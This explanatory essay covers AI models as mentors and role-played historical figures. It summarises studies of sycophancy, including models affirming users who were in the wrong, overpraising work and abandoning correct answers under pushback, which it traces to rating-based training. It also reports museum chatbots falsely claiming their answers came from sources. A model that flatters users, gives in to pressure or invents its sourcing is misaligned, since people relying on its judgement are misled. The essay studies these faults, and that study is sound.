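Flattery comes largely from the later stage of training, when developers teach a model to give responses people want. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, quotes OpenAI's account of this stage. The developer first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses. The model then produces its own answers, and the developer adjusts it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Many of the scores come from people's ratings, or from a second model trained to predict them.

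Suppose the warehouse worker's cover letter is mediocre and the model drafts two replies. One calls the letter strong and suggests a small change, while the other points out that it gives no reason to hire her. If 55 out of 100 raters prefer the first reply, training makes replies like it slightly more likely. If raters enjoy agreement even a little more than correction, that preference adds up over many thousands of ratings, and the model can learn to flatter people without anyone intending it.

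OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because it made the model too sycophantic. According to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

Flattery does more damage in a mentor than in a search tool. If the worker looks up a logistics firm's address, the answer has nothing to do with her opinion of herself, and she will soon find out if it is wrong. When she asks a mentor whether her letter is good, she wants a judgement that she can't yet make herself. Most mentoring is like tutoring, which Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) describe in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* as a setting where learners trust the answer and rarely verify it.

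### How often do models take the user's side?

The best-known evidence concerns people's behaviour rather than their work. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. On average, the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did.

| What the models responded to | Number | Humans affirmed the action | Models affirmed the action |
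|---|---|---|---|
| General requests for advice | 3,027 | 39% | About 87% |
| Reddit posts whose author the community had judged to be in the wrong | 2,000 | 0% | 51% |
| Statements about harmful acts, such as faking a supervisor's signature | 6,560 | Not compared | 47% |

The 87% assumes that the published gap of 48% is in percentage points, as the paper's charts seem to show. The headline figure of 49% also matches the average of 48, 51 and 47. If these figures are in percentage points, the gap is larger than the phrase "49% more often" suggests.

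Other features of the tests make the models look worse. The rates leave out replies that neither clearly affirmed nor rejected the action, so for a typical model only 885 of the 3,027 advice questions counted. The human rate on the Reddit posts is 0% because Cheng and colleagues chose only posts where the community had condemned the author. Still, an adviser who sides with half of those authors isn't much help to someone who wants to know whether to apologise.

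### What does being affirmed do to people?

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, and read one reply that either affirmed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat with an AI that either affirmed or criticised their actions. The table compares people who received affirmation with people who received criticism.

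| Rating | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | 62% higher | 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 28% lower | 21% lower | 10% lower |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people already had opinions. On a seven-point scale, affirmation raised their belief that they were right by about one point and lowered their willingness to make amends by half a point. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read affirmation.

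People also preferred the affirming AI. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted it 6% to 9% more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Some called it "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view. Developers train AI on ratings like these, so the experiments support the explanation that flattery comes from this training.

In one experiment, half the participants believed that a person had written a reply, and the rest knew it came from an AI. Those who knew trusted the reply less, but it changed their opinions just as much. A warm, humanlike style made no difference to participants' opinions either.

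The experiments compared an AI that affirmed people with one that disapproved of what they had done. They had no neutral condition, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the real conflicts, nobody knew who was in the right, so some of the people who became more confident may have had good reason to. The experiments show more clearly that people move towards an AI's verdict than that the critical verdict was correct. They also measured what people intended to do, not whether anyone made up with a friend.

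Flattery about work may have different effects. In the writing experiment described earlier, drafts improved by about the same amount whether the feedback came from a flattering or an objective version of an AI. A writer can ignore a compliment and still use the suggestion that follows it. Flattery is more dangerous when she has to decide whether the letter is ready to send or whether she is ready to apply.

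### How often does it happen in real conversations?

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines conversations people had for their own reasons. The company sampled 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, kept those from about 639,000 different users, and found almost 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 27% of these concerned health, 26% careers, 12% relationships and 11% money.

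Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether Claude had been sycophantic. It considered whether Claude was willing to disagree, kept to its position when challenged, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. In some of the relationship conversations, Claude agreed that a partner was at fault after hearing only one side, or helped the user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

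Relationship conversations make up 12% of the total and are sycophantic 25% of the time, so they contribute 3 percentage points of the overall 9% rate, or about a third of the sycophantic conversations. Without them, the rate falls to about 7%. Anthropic names only relationships and spirituality as exceptions, so the rates for careers and personal development were presumably much closer to 7% than to 25%.

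The rate was 18% when users pushed back and 9% when they didn't. Some of that gap may come from the subject, since people pushed back most often about relationships. But the gap is a problem for anyone who argues with an AI mentor to test its advice, because a chatbot that changes its answer may be correcting a mistake or just giving in.

People return to a mentor many times, which makes them more likely to encounter sycophancy at least once. If each conversation has a 9% chance of being sycophantic and the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one sycophantic conversation in 20 is about 85%, because the chance of none is 0.91^20, or about 15%.

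One person's conversations aren't independent of each other. Someone who argues with every answer will probably get many sycophantic replies, while someone who asks about pension rules may get none, so fewer than 85% of people would get at least one. The harm also depends on the conversation. Undeserved praise for a practice paragraph matters much less to the warehouse worker than agreement that she should resign tomorrow without a plan. The trial of everyday advice found that people often follow an AI's advice even when they describe their problem as very serious.

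The 9% figure comes from a model's judgments, so it is only as reliable as the model's criteria for sycophancy. Anthropic did have people check a small share of those judgments, using conversations that users had agreed to share. The people in the sample may also be better protected than others, since users mentioned having sought help elsewhere, such as from family or a professional, in 22% of conversations. But some told Claude they were using AI because they couldn't reach or afford a professional, and they had less chance of hearing a second opinion.

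### Does the praise fit the work?

One user in Anthropic's study wanted Claude to validate their writing, and eventually asked it to estimate their intelligence from the writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave an excessively flattering answer. Mythos Preview, a newer model, declined to give an estimate because it had too little information.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, measured how often this sort of thing happens. They treat praise as excessive only when it goes beyond what the work and the person's experience justify. Telling a five-year-old "Great job!" for a correct sum is reasonable, but telling an engineer the same thing is not. Their measure has three parts:

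1. **Praise given (P).** A model finds each sentence that praises the user, rates its strength and adds up the ratings. "That's correct" counts for very little and "exceptionally insightful" for a lot.
2. **Praise warranted (W).** This depends on the gap between the quality of the contribution (V) and the quality expected from that person (E), both on a scale from 0 to 1. The formula is W = α × σ(β₀ + β₁(V − E)), where σ is an S-shaped curve, so warranted praise rises with better work but levels off. The researchers estimated α, β₀ and β₁ from replies that they had labelled by hand.
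3. **Excess praise.** This is P − W, or zero if the model gave less praise than the work warranted.

If the warehouse worker's letter deserves a score of 0.5 and people with her experience usually score 0.3, then V − E is 0.2 and some praise is warranted. If a professional editor expected to score 0.9 had written the same letter, V − E would be −0.4 and the same praise would probably be excessive. The actual measure combines three such calculations, one each for praise of the person, the effort and the result.

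The researchers gave four models short contributions from invented users. Half of the contributions ended with the question "What do you think?"

| Model | Excess praise without the question | Excess praise with the question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.1% | 15.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.0% | 13.9% |
| Qwen3 30B | 20.4% | 37.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 29.1% | 35.6% |

Anyone who wants feedback has to ask for an opinion, but asking increased excess praise in every model. Vennemeyer and colleagues suggest that models may treat the question as a request for reassurance.

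The subject made an even bigger difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise in 0.3% of replies about chemistry and 1.3% about economics, but in 41.9% of replies to moral reasoning. The rates for moral reasoning were 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. Claude said the meaningless sentence "The universe is the ground of a jumble of balance" had a "poetic, contemplative quality." All the models were especially likely to praise excessively when they called a contribution insightful or nuanced, and less likely to when they praised someone for completing a task.

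The models praised better work more, but by much less than it deserved. For GPT-5.4, the amount of praise warranted rose about 200-fold from the least to the most deserving tenth of cases, while the praise it gave rose only about fourfold. This is a serious weakness in a mentor, because a worker who gets nearly the same compliment for a careless draft and a careful one can't use it to tell which is better.

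Whether praise is excessive is partly a matter of opinion. Two teachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, labelled some of the replies and agreed only moderately with each other (0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less with the researchers (0.45). Still, the measure predicted the teachers' verdicts better than simpler methods, including an earlier measure of how far a model validates users and accepts their account of events. A model that seldom takes users' side could therefore still overpraise their writing.

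The contributions were short, and none was a cover letter or a talk. A cover letter probably falls somewhere between chemistry and moral reasoning, because a spelling mistake is plainly wrong, but there is no answer key for whether a letter makes someone worth interviewing. Tan and colleagues found that a description of the writer alone can also change the amount of praise.

### Will a tutor stand by a correction?

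An AI can also be honest at first and then back down. Kasneci and Kasneci tested this with 360 common misconceptions in six subjects, including physics, economics and biology. A simulated student stated the misconception, the AI tutor replied, and the student then pressed the tutor to agree. The researchers checked whether the tutor's second reply still corrected the mistake. A reply failed if it endorsed the misconception or substantially blurred the correction, but not merely for being polite.

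The researchers used three kinds of pressure on the tutors. For an example outside school, suppose the warehouse worker thinks the first delivery should go into the lorry first, which would bury it behind everything else. The middle column shows how she might press the point, and the last two show how often the tutors gave way in the researchers' own tests.

| Pressure | What the worker might say | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
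|---|---|---|---|
| Expert language from the wrong context | "Warehouses work on first in, first out." | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Authority | "My supervisor's notes say I'm right." | 16.8% | 15.3% |
| Feelings | "Please don't tell me I'm wrong the day before my interview." | 18.1% | 8.9% |

A worker who cites "first in, first out" as a rule for loading lorries is misapplying it, because it means using up old stock before new stock. But an AI tutor may respond to the familiar phrase by explaining why the worker is right.

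GPT-5.2 and Claude each gave in to students about 14% of the time overall, but under different kinds of pressure. How confident the student sounded made little difference to GPT-5.2. Claude gave in most often, 27% of the time, when hesitant students used expert language.

The true failure rate may be higher. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 found no failures among its own, while Claude flagged 14.1% of them. The researchers settled the disagreements themselves, nearly always in favour of the stricter verdict. They also checked 98 cases where the two judges had agreed, and found that 10 replies the judges had passed were failures. If the judges missed failures at the same rate elsewhere, the tutors gave way about 23% of the time. These results are also a reason to be wary of low flattery rates measured by a single AI judge.

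The students weren't real, so the test can't show whether anyone would have kept believing the mistake. TUM's *Why AI Tutors Need Corrective Courage* (2026), a summary from the researchers' university, recommends testing tutors under each kind of pressure before schools use them, but the warehouse worker has no school to do this for her.

### Can developers train the flattery out?

Anthropic used its findings to change how it trained later models. It identified how people push back in conversations where Claude gives in, such as by criticising its first assessment or supplying a lot of one-sided detail. It then built artificial conversations about relationships around these patterns. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave.

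To test the result, the company had newer models continue real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, as if the earlier replies were their own. This is hard because models tend to stay consistent with what they have already said. On relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved in other areas. When one user asked whether their texts were clingy, Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer under pressure. Opus 4.7 replied that the texts weren't clingy but noted that the user had described anxious thoughts throughout the conversation.

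The rate of sycophancy halved on this test, but it may not have fallen from 25% to 12.5% in ordinary relationship conversations. Many other things also changed between the two models, and Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the improvement. Even if the overall rate of 9% fell by half, someone who had 20 independent conversations would still have about a 60% chance of encountering sycophancy in at least one.

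Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to go further, because users prefer flattering models and return to them. They want regulators to require tests for sycophancy before companies release a model. Anthropic's work shows that a company will sometimes act against this incentive, but Anthropic chose the test, ran it and supplied the judge.

### What do the developers' rules say?

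OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In early 2025, OpenAI summarised its rules as including "critical feedback when appropriate". *SpecEval* (2025) points out that the Spec already prohibited sycophancy when OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. A written rule therefore doesn't guarantee honest behaviour, especially if the training rewards something else.

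OpenAI revised the Spec in October 2026, and its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* organises it around five values, including honesty and human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the model should approach questions objectively by default. A user can ask it to argue for a particular view, but it shouldn't adopt one just because it thinks the user wants to hear it. So if the warehouse worker asks whether her letter is good, she should get an honest assessment even if she obviously hopes for a yes.

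The new Spec also addresses reliance by directing the model to strengthen human agency, which it defines as people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes its warning against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", and equally against one that privately decides what a person really wants. If someone is about to send an angry email, for instance, the model can mention that they might regret it but leave the choice to them, much as a good human mentor would.

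Anthropic's constitution also calls for guidance that is honest and preserves people's autonomy, and the company has begun to report how well its models follow these principles. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI relies on rules of action and Anthropic on character. He also complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. A nervous applicant with a weak letter is a fairly hard case, because honesty and care seem to call for different replies.

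In *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (March 2026), Guo and Wolfe published tests of how well OpenAI's models follow the company's Model Spec. In October, OpenAI acknowledged that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*.

### Does asking for harsh criticism help?

People who distrust an AI's praise often tell it to be harsh. This will usually get them more criticism, but it also reveals what they want to hear. If a model praises weak letters because it adjusts its feedback to users' wishes, it may also attack a good letter when asked to be harsh.

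Criticism is only informative if the model gives it more often to bad work than to good. Suppose half of all cover letters have a weak opening, and a model told to be harsh criticises 90% of the weak openings but also 80% of the strong ones. If it criticises the warehouse worker's opening, the chance that the opening is weak rises from 50% to only 53% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)), so she might rewrite a good paragraph unnecessarily.

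Those percentages are invented, but the risk is plausible. The models that Vennemeyer and colleagues tested adjusted their praise only slightly to the quality of the work, and asking a model to be harsh doesn't obviously make it better at judging quality. Unearned criticism can also be as persuasive as unearned praise. In Cheng and colleagues' experiment on real conflicts, the researchers had set up the critical AI to disapprove of people, and those people still became less sure that they were right.

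The worker can test the model herself. She could give it her letter and an older, worse draft, without saying who wrote them, and ask which one a hiring manager would prefer and why. Then she could start a new conversation and reverse the order. If the model always prefers whichever letter comes first, its comparison is useless. She could also remove an important fact, such as how many lorries she scheduled, and check that the model points out the gap in that version but not in the complete one.

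She can also ask for something more specific, for example a list of claims in the letter that have no evidence behind them. She can check each item against the letter, which she can't do with a verdict like "this is a strong letter" or "this is mediocre". None of this gives her a planner's knowledge of what the job requires. A model might pass every test and still lack the information that the firm cares most about late paperwork.

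### Do human mentors tell the truth?

Human mentors soften what they say too. As noted earlier, teachers overpraise some students' work and hold back criticism. Kasneci and Kasneci cite research on politeness that predicts people will tone down corrections that could embarrass someone. They acknowledge that softening can be sensible, since harsh feedback makes some learners give up, and that a tutor sometimes has good reason to defer to a teacher's way of doing things.

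The human advice in Cheng and colleagues' comparison came from crowdsourced replies, largely by strangers who would never meet the person they were judging. A mentor who has to see the warehouse worker again next week has more reason to be gentle, so the gap between an AI and her actual mentor, if she had one, would probably be smaller than the gap in the study. Flattery from a person isn't safer, because an affirming reply shifted participants' opinions just as much when they believed a human had written it, and they trusted it more.

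Human mentors have some reasons to be honest that a chatbot lacks. A planner who recommends the worker to a colleague will look foolish if her work is poor, so he has a reason to tell her first. He may also find out whether she got the job, and can change his advice if she didn't. An AI can combine bad news with encouragement, as the Ugandan mentors did, but the worker can't yet count on it to do so when she is clearly hoping for praise.

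## How accurately can an AI speak as a historical figure?

AI can now imitate a historical period fairly well, but it is less reliable at giving the views of a particular person who lived in it. The best models of 2026 score above 90 out of 100 on questions about what people of the time knew. Their writing in a period voice still reads as pastiche, and a model may drop a figure's real beliefs when a user pushes back. If someone asks about something the figure never considered, such as an e-book, no document can show whether the answer is right.

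### What happens when you tell a model to be Darwin?

Marks, Lindsey and Olah argue in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026) that a language model learns to imitate many people and characters during its initial training. To predict the next words of a speech by Barack Obama, for example, it needs some model of Obama. On this view, the helpful assistant that people normally talk to is another of these characters, which later training refines. Telling the model to be Darwin asks it to play a different one. The researchers find this picture useful but aren't sure how complete it is.

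The model's Darwin draws on much more than Darwin. Its training text probably includes his books and letters, but also biographies, school textbooks, arguments about him online and modern writing on every other subject. Suppose a user asks "Darwin" how children come to resemble their parents, and gets this invented but plausible reply:

> I supposed that every part of the body sheds tiny gemmules, which gather in the reproductive organs. If only I had read Mendel, I would have seen that inheritance comes in separate units, which your genes carry.

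The opening sentence describes a hypothesis Darwin published in 1868. The regret about Mendel comes from later writers, who often feel it on Darwin's behalf. The word "gene" dates from 1909, 27 years after Darwin died. All three sentences use "I" or "your" in the same confident voice, so a reader who doesn't already know the history can't tell them apart.

### Four standards of accuracy

Whether this Darwin is accurate depends on what the user wants from him.

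| Standard | Question | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Quotation | Did Darwin write or say these words? | The original text |
| Known views | Did he hold this opinion? | His books and letters, with their dates, since people change their minds |
| Period | Could someone of his time have known this and put it this way? | Other writing from the period |
| Extension | What would he think about something he never considered? | Nothing, though some guesses have better arguments behind them |

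An answer can meet one standard and fail another. For example, a clear modern summary of natural selection gives Darwin's known view in words he never used. The standards can also conflict, because an AI that speaks only from what Darwin knew can't comment on gene editing.

Quotation is the easiest standard to check, and models do poorly on a closely related task. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models who wrote each of thousands of quotations. The strongest, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, named the right author only about a quarter of the time, and several managed less than 10%. They did better with more famous authors, and with white men than with other authors of similar fame. The models had no web search, and naming an author is a different task from reproducing the author's words. Still, if a model often can't match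 a real quotation to its author, any quotation it attributes to someone is worth checking.

### Does the character know when he died?

Bai, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Incongruence*, tested whether models keep a character's knowledge within the character's lifetime. They told four models to play 100 real people who died between 1890 and 1993, and asked each character about American presidents. Some questions gave a president's number ("Who was the 41st U.S. president?"), and others gave a year within 30 years before or after the character's death. The researchers expected each character to answer questions about its own lifetime and decline the rest. Without a role to play, every model answered every question correctly.

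| Model | Declined questions about events after the character's death | Correct when it didn't decline |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.7% | 92% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9.6% | Just under 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Under 3% | 92% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | Under 3% | About 92% |

In 60% of the cases where Llama declined to answer, it then answered anyway. Playing Marie Curie, whose husband Pierre died in 1906, it said it didn't know the 46th president, then added, "Let me ask my husband. Oh, he told me it's Joe Biden."

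The instructions probably caused some of these failures, because they required only the answer, which discourages declining to answer, and didn't mention any limit on what the character knew. Bai and colleagues also accept that some users prefer a Marilyn Monroe who can discuss current politics. That preference doesn't excuse the wrong answers, which appeared even when the models played living people.

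The researchers then gave the models each character's year of death and told them to compare it with the date of the event. This stricter instruction made the models more faithful to their characters. Llama declined about 94% of the questions it should have declined, and Gemma nearly 70%. But their accuracy on the questions they did answer fell by a further 6.5 and 8.1 percentage points, respectively.

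These models are old and mostly small, and newer ones may follow such instructions better. *CHARM* (2026), a newer set of tests, separates two abilities that the presidents test mixes. One is saying where a character's knowledge ends when asked directly. The other is staying within that limit when a question only mentions something modern.

### Does the model believe what its character says?

A model playing Darwin may assert that light travels through an invisible "aether", as many Victorians thought. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked inside two models to see whether playing such a role changes what the models treat as true. They used 15 personas, ten historical figures and five general types from different eras. For each one, they wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have believed and 120 others, also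 false and on similar topics, that the person would have rejected.

To measure "belief", they recorded the numbers inside a model as it processed 800 true and 800 false statements, and trained a simple classifier, called a truth probe, to tell the two sets apart. They then applied the probe to the outdated beliefs, using a scale where 0 was the average for false statements and 1 the average for true ones.

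The researchers also tested how firmly the models held these beliefs. They had a model assert an outdated belief in character, then replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Separately, they asked questions whose answers depended on the belief. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after two kinds of fine-tuning (further training on a small set of examples).

| Training | Shift towards "true" on the probe | Stood by the belief when challenged | Reasoned from the belief |
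|---|---|---|---|
| Light: 300 answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deep: the character's voice, worldview and descriptions of itself | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |

Most users only write an instruction such as "You are Charles Darwin", which had less effect than either kind of training. With that instruction, Llama gave the right name, birthplace and era every time, but what it represented as true hardly changed, so the user is talking to a modern model playing a role.

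Sturgeon and colleagues found that when someone argued with the character, a model often withdrew an outdated belief while still speaking as the historical figure. The user then seems to have talked Darwin out of an opinion that the real Darwin may have held until he died. Deep training reduces this problem, but the deeply trained models also denied modern facts far more often than the original model did, which may suit a history lesson but is a bad trait in an adviser.

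The probe may partly measure how plausible a statement sounds rather than whether the model treats it as true. Its scores predicted which statements a model would defend, but only weakly.

### Can a model write like someone from the past?

In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave newer models a broader test of 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts published between 1831 and 1930. Depending on the question, the models had to supply a fact or definition as people then understood it, a passage from a particular point of view, or a line of dialogue for a character in a novel. The researchers avoided famous authors because the models might have memorised their words.

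In one question, the model was asked how important the British politician Thomas Babington Macaulay had been to Western education in India. It had to answer as Baman Das Basu, an Indian nationalist historian, would have in 1922. Basu credited Indians, who had founded the Hindu College long before Macaulay wrote his well-known memorandum. A British commission had credited Macaulay in its 1882 report, so an answer crediting him would be authentic for the period but would not be Basu's.

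A judge model scored the written passages by comparing each answer with the real text and with several wrong answers. Real passages average 90 on this scale. Separate software estimated when a passage was written and how easily it would pass for real writing of the period.

| Model | Knowledge and inference | Writing from a period viewpoint | Average years too modern | Passes for real period writing (out of 100) |
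|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65.0 | 26.0 | 79 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.9 | 44.0 | 28 | 12 |
| GPT-4.1 after fine-tuning | 62.7 | 53.8 | 3 | 88 |
| GPT-5.6 | 92.3 | 71.7 | 7 | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1 | 71.4 | 4 | 24 |
| Talkie 1930, chat version | 22.6 | 32.9 | 13 | 32 |

AI models have improved quickly. According to Underwood and colleagues, readers are about five percentage points more likely to prefer a model's answer for every ten points by which it leads another model in period writing. At that rate, readers would choose GPT-5.6 over GPT-4o about 73% of the time.

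Models still exaggerate. They fill Victorian dialogue with "thee" and "thou" where the speakers wouldn't have used them, and make female characters too pious. When the researchers showed models one of their own weak answers beside the real passage, the models picked the real one 71% to 84% of the time, but someone chatting with an AI "Darwin" has no real passage to compare with the reply.

Models use the description of the writer. When researchers paired questions with the wrong descriptions, GPT-5.4's score for period writing fell from 68 to 54. But it kept most of its score even when writing as the wrong kind of person, so a fairly high score doesn't show that a model has captured one individual's outlook.

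Another approach is to keep modern text out of the training data. Talkie's developers trained it only on English text published before 1930, so its knowledge is limited by training rather than role-play, as *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) points out. This should stop it from discussing Joe Biden, but it can still draw on text published up to almost half a century after Darwin's death. Talkie also did badly on most of the written questions, perhaps because it is far smaller than the leading models and struggled to follow complicated instructions.

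### Does a persona add expertise?

An AI speaking as "an experienced logistics planner" is more useful to the warehouse worker than one speaking as Darwin. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all suggested giving models such expert roles. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether these roles make answers more accurate. They gave six models 198 very hard science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, and asked each question 25 times under each instruction.

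Expert roles didn't reliably improve accuracy. On the science questions, none helped any model, even when the role matched the subject. On the other set, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved, gaining about nine percentage points in the role of an engineering expert. Roles with little knowledge, such as a layperson or toddler, often made answers worse. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about ten points on the science questions in the role of a young child who mixes things up. With so many combinations tested, either gain may be due to chance.

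Answering multiple-choice science questions is very different from giving advice, and newer tests have produced partly different results. Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, also found that expert roles hurt factual recall, with accuracy on a general knowledge test falling from 71.6% to 68.0% or lower. But the roles raised scores for writing and several other open-ended tasks. In one example, a model was asked to write an email requesting a supervisor's feedback. When it played a writing expert, it added a subject line and listed the points for comment, and another model acting as judge scored the email 9 out of 10, up from 7 without the role.

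*When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a test closer to mentoring, with 1,140 open questions that mostly asked for advice. GPT-4o mini answered each question with and without an expert role, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from 1 to 5. The table compares the scores without a role to the scores with roles chosen by the best method.

| What the judge scored | No role | Well-matched expert role |
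|---|---|---|
| Depth of expertise | 3.64 | 3.92 |
| Clarity | 4.90 | 4.55 |
| Accuracy | 4.05 | 4.01 |
| Overall, questions asking for advice | 4.38 | 4.40 |
| Overall, questions asking for an explanation | 4.44 | 4.32 |
| Overall, all questions | 4.39 | 4.38 |

The role made answers longer, with more caveats and technical terms. A judge can easily mistake these for depth, and a beginner probably can too. So a role may give the worker a planner's vocabulary and a more careful format, but these tests are no evidence that the role adds any knowledge about loading lorries.

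### Lively or accurate? The museum chatbots

Museums have to decide how much invention they can accept from such characters. At the Dalí Museum in Florida, visitors can pick up a lobster-shaped telephone and talk to a computer-generated Salvador Dalí about anything they like. The National Gallery of Denmark was more cautious with the sculptor Anne Marie Carl-Nielsen, and let its chatbot answer only from sources the museum had chosen. Løvlie (2026) reports in *If These Walls Could Talk* that the chatbot couldn't answer most of the questions visitors might ask, such as what she had loved or hated. An art critic called its answers bland. The museum ended up printing cards with questions the chatbot could answer.

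Engstrøm and Løvlie (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model as Design Material*, compared stricter and looser rules at the Workers' Museum in Copenhagen, where they used ChatGPT to voice mannequins of nineteenth-century workers on strike. All three characters had the same historical material but different instructions for questions it didn't cover. Lars had to say he knew nothing about the topic, Jørgen had to change the subject, and Erik had no instructions for such questions.

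Most of the ten people who tried Erik and Lars preferred Erik, including the two museum employees, who had worried about misinformation beforehand but soon got tired of Lars. Visitors asked about pets and favourite foods, which the sources didn't cover.

The researchers found no factual errors in the answers to 108 questions. This is limited evidence of accuracy, because some answers concerned invented details, such as an imaginary worker's favourite food, that can't be wrong. The characters also sometimes said that their information came from the museum's sources when it didn't. That is a serious fault in an adviser, because a reference to a source persuades careful users to stop checking.

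Løvlie suggests making the fiction obvious. In a later version at the Workers' Museum, a character's life story came from the historical novel *Pelle the Conqueror*. Students also designed a Viking sorceress who tells visitors' fortunes in verse, which people are unlikely to mistake for history. This works well for people who want an encounter with the past, but it doesn't help someone who plans to act on what the character tells them.

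### Asking "Agatha Christie" about e-books

Christie died in 1976, about 30 years before Amazon let authors publish e-books for its Kindle. Companies have offered advice under famous names, including Grammarly's Expert Review and BBC Maestro's Christie course, but anyone can also ask a general chatbot to play her. Suppose a new crime writer asks "Christie" how to self-publish an e-book, and the model gives this reply, invented for the example:

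> Several publishers turned down my first detective novel, my dear, and when one accepted it I was too pleased to study the contract. So I would read the platform's terms before uploading anything. I would also pay for an editor and a good cover, keep the price low, put a chapter of the next book at the end, and play fair with my readers. As I always said, a good murder sells itself.

| Part of the reply | What it could rest on | Standard it meets |
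|---|---|---|
| The rejections and the contract | Christie's autobiography, which tells this story | Known facts, in the model's wording |
| "Play fair with your readers" | Her membership of the Detection Club, whose writers promised to give readers a fair chance | Known views, probably |
| "Read the platform's terms" | Her regret about her own contract, applied to something she never saw | Extension |
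| The editor, cover, price and extra chapter | Modern guides to self-publishing | None |
| "My dear" | Perhaps her character Miss Marple, or a television version of her | Doubtful as period style |
| "As I always said, a good murder sells itself" | Nothing | Fails as a quotation |

Under the strict rule that Bai and colleagues tested, "Christie" should have declined the question, which would have been the most faithful reply but the least useful. The most practical advice, about price and covers, doesn't come from her, though her name may lead the writer to trust it more than the same advice on an anonymous blog. The warning about contracts is sensible whoever gives it, but we can only guess that Christie would have given it.

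The writer would do better to make two separate requests. She could ask the model what Christie wrote about publishing, with the book and passage for each claim, and look up those passages. Then she could ask it for current advice on e-books in its own voice, and check the price and contract terms on the platform's website.

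## What happens when AI advice carries a famous person's name?

A famous name can make AI advice more appealing and believable without making it better, and using the name can wrong the person it belongs to. Grammarly, a writing assistant, had both problems with a feature that put AI-written comments under the names of writers and scholars who had never agreed to take part. An Agatha Christie course from BBC Maestro, an online-learning company, avoided much of both problems, but its Christie can't answer students' questions.

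### How Expert Review worked

Grammarly launched Expert Review in August 2025 for subscribers paying $12 a month. It attracted little attention until March 2026, when Wired reported that the tool offered reviews from authors "dead or alive" (Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice* quotes the headline). Journalists at The Verge then found their own names in it. The other "experts" included the novelist Stephen King, two dead authors (the astronomer Carl Sagan and the feminist writer bell hooks), and less famous academics. Literary Hub's *Grammarly pulled its weird AI feature impersonating writers without permission* mentions a University of Birmingham professor who was upset to see the historian David Abulafia among them.

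The journalist Julia Angwin was another of the experts. Her lawsuit's opening document, *Class Action Complaint* (2026), describes what a user saw:

1. Grammarly announced that it was reading the text and finding experts to review it.
2. It said it was "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin" and listed her credentials, including her time as a Pulitzer Prize finalist.
3. Her name appeared beside a passage with a short comment, such as "Sharpen the opening".
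4. Clicking on the comment opened a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by her.
5. A button inserted sample text into the draft.

Users couldn't pick their reviewer. When the technology journalist Casey Newton tested the tool, he could only click on topics and see whom it suggested (Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*). For a colleague's report about a protest, the tool suggested opening with sensory details such as chalk dust in the air, and presented this advice under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. Newton thought the advice was acceptable but bland, and saw no reason to attach Carreyrou's name to it.

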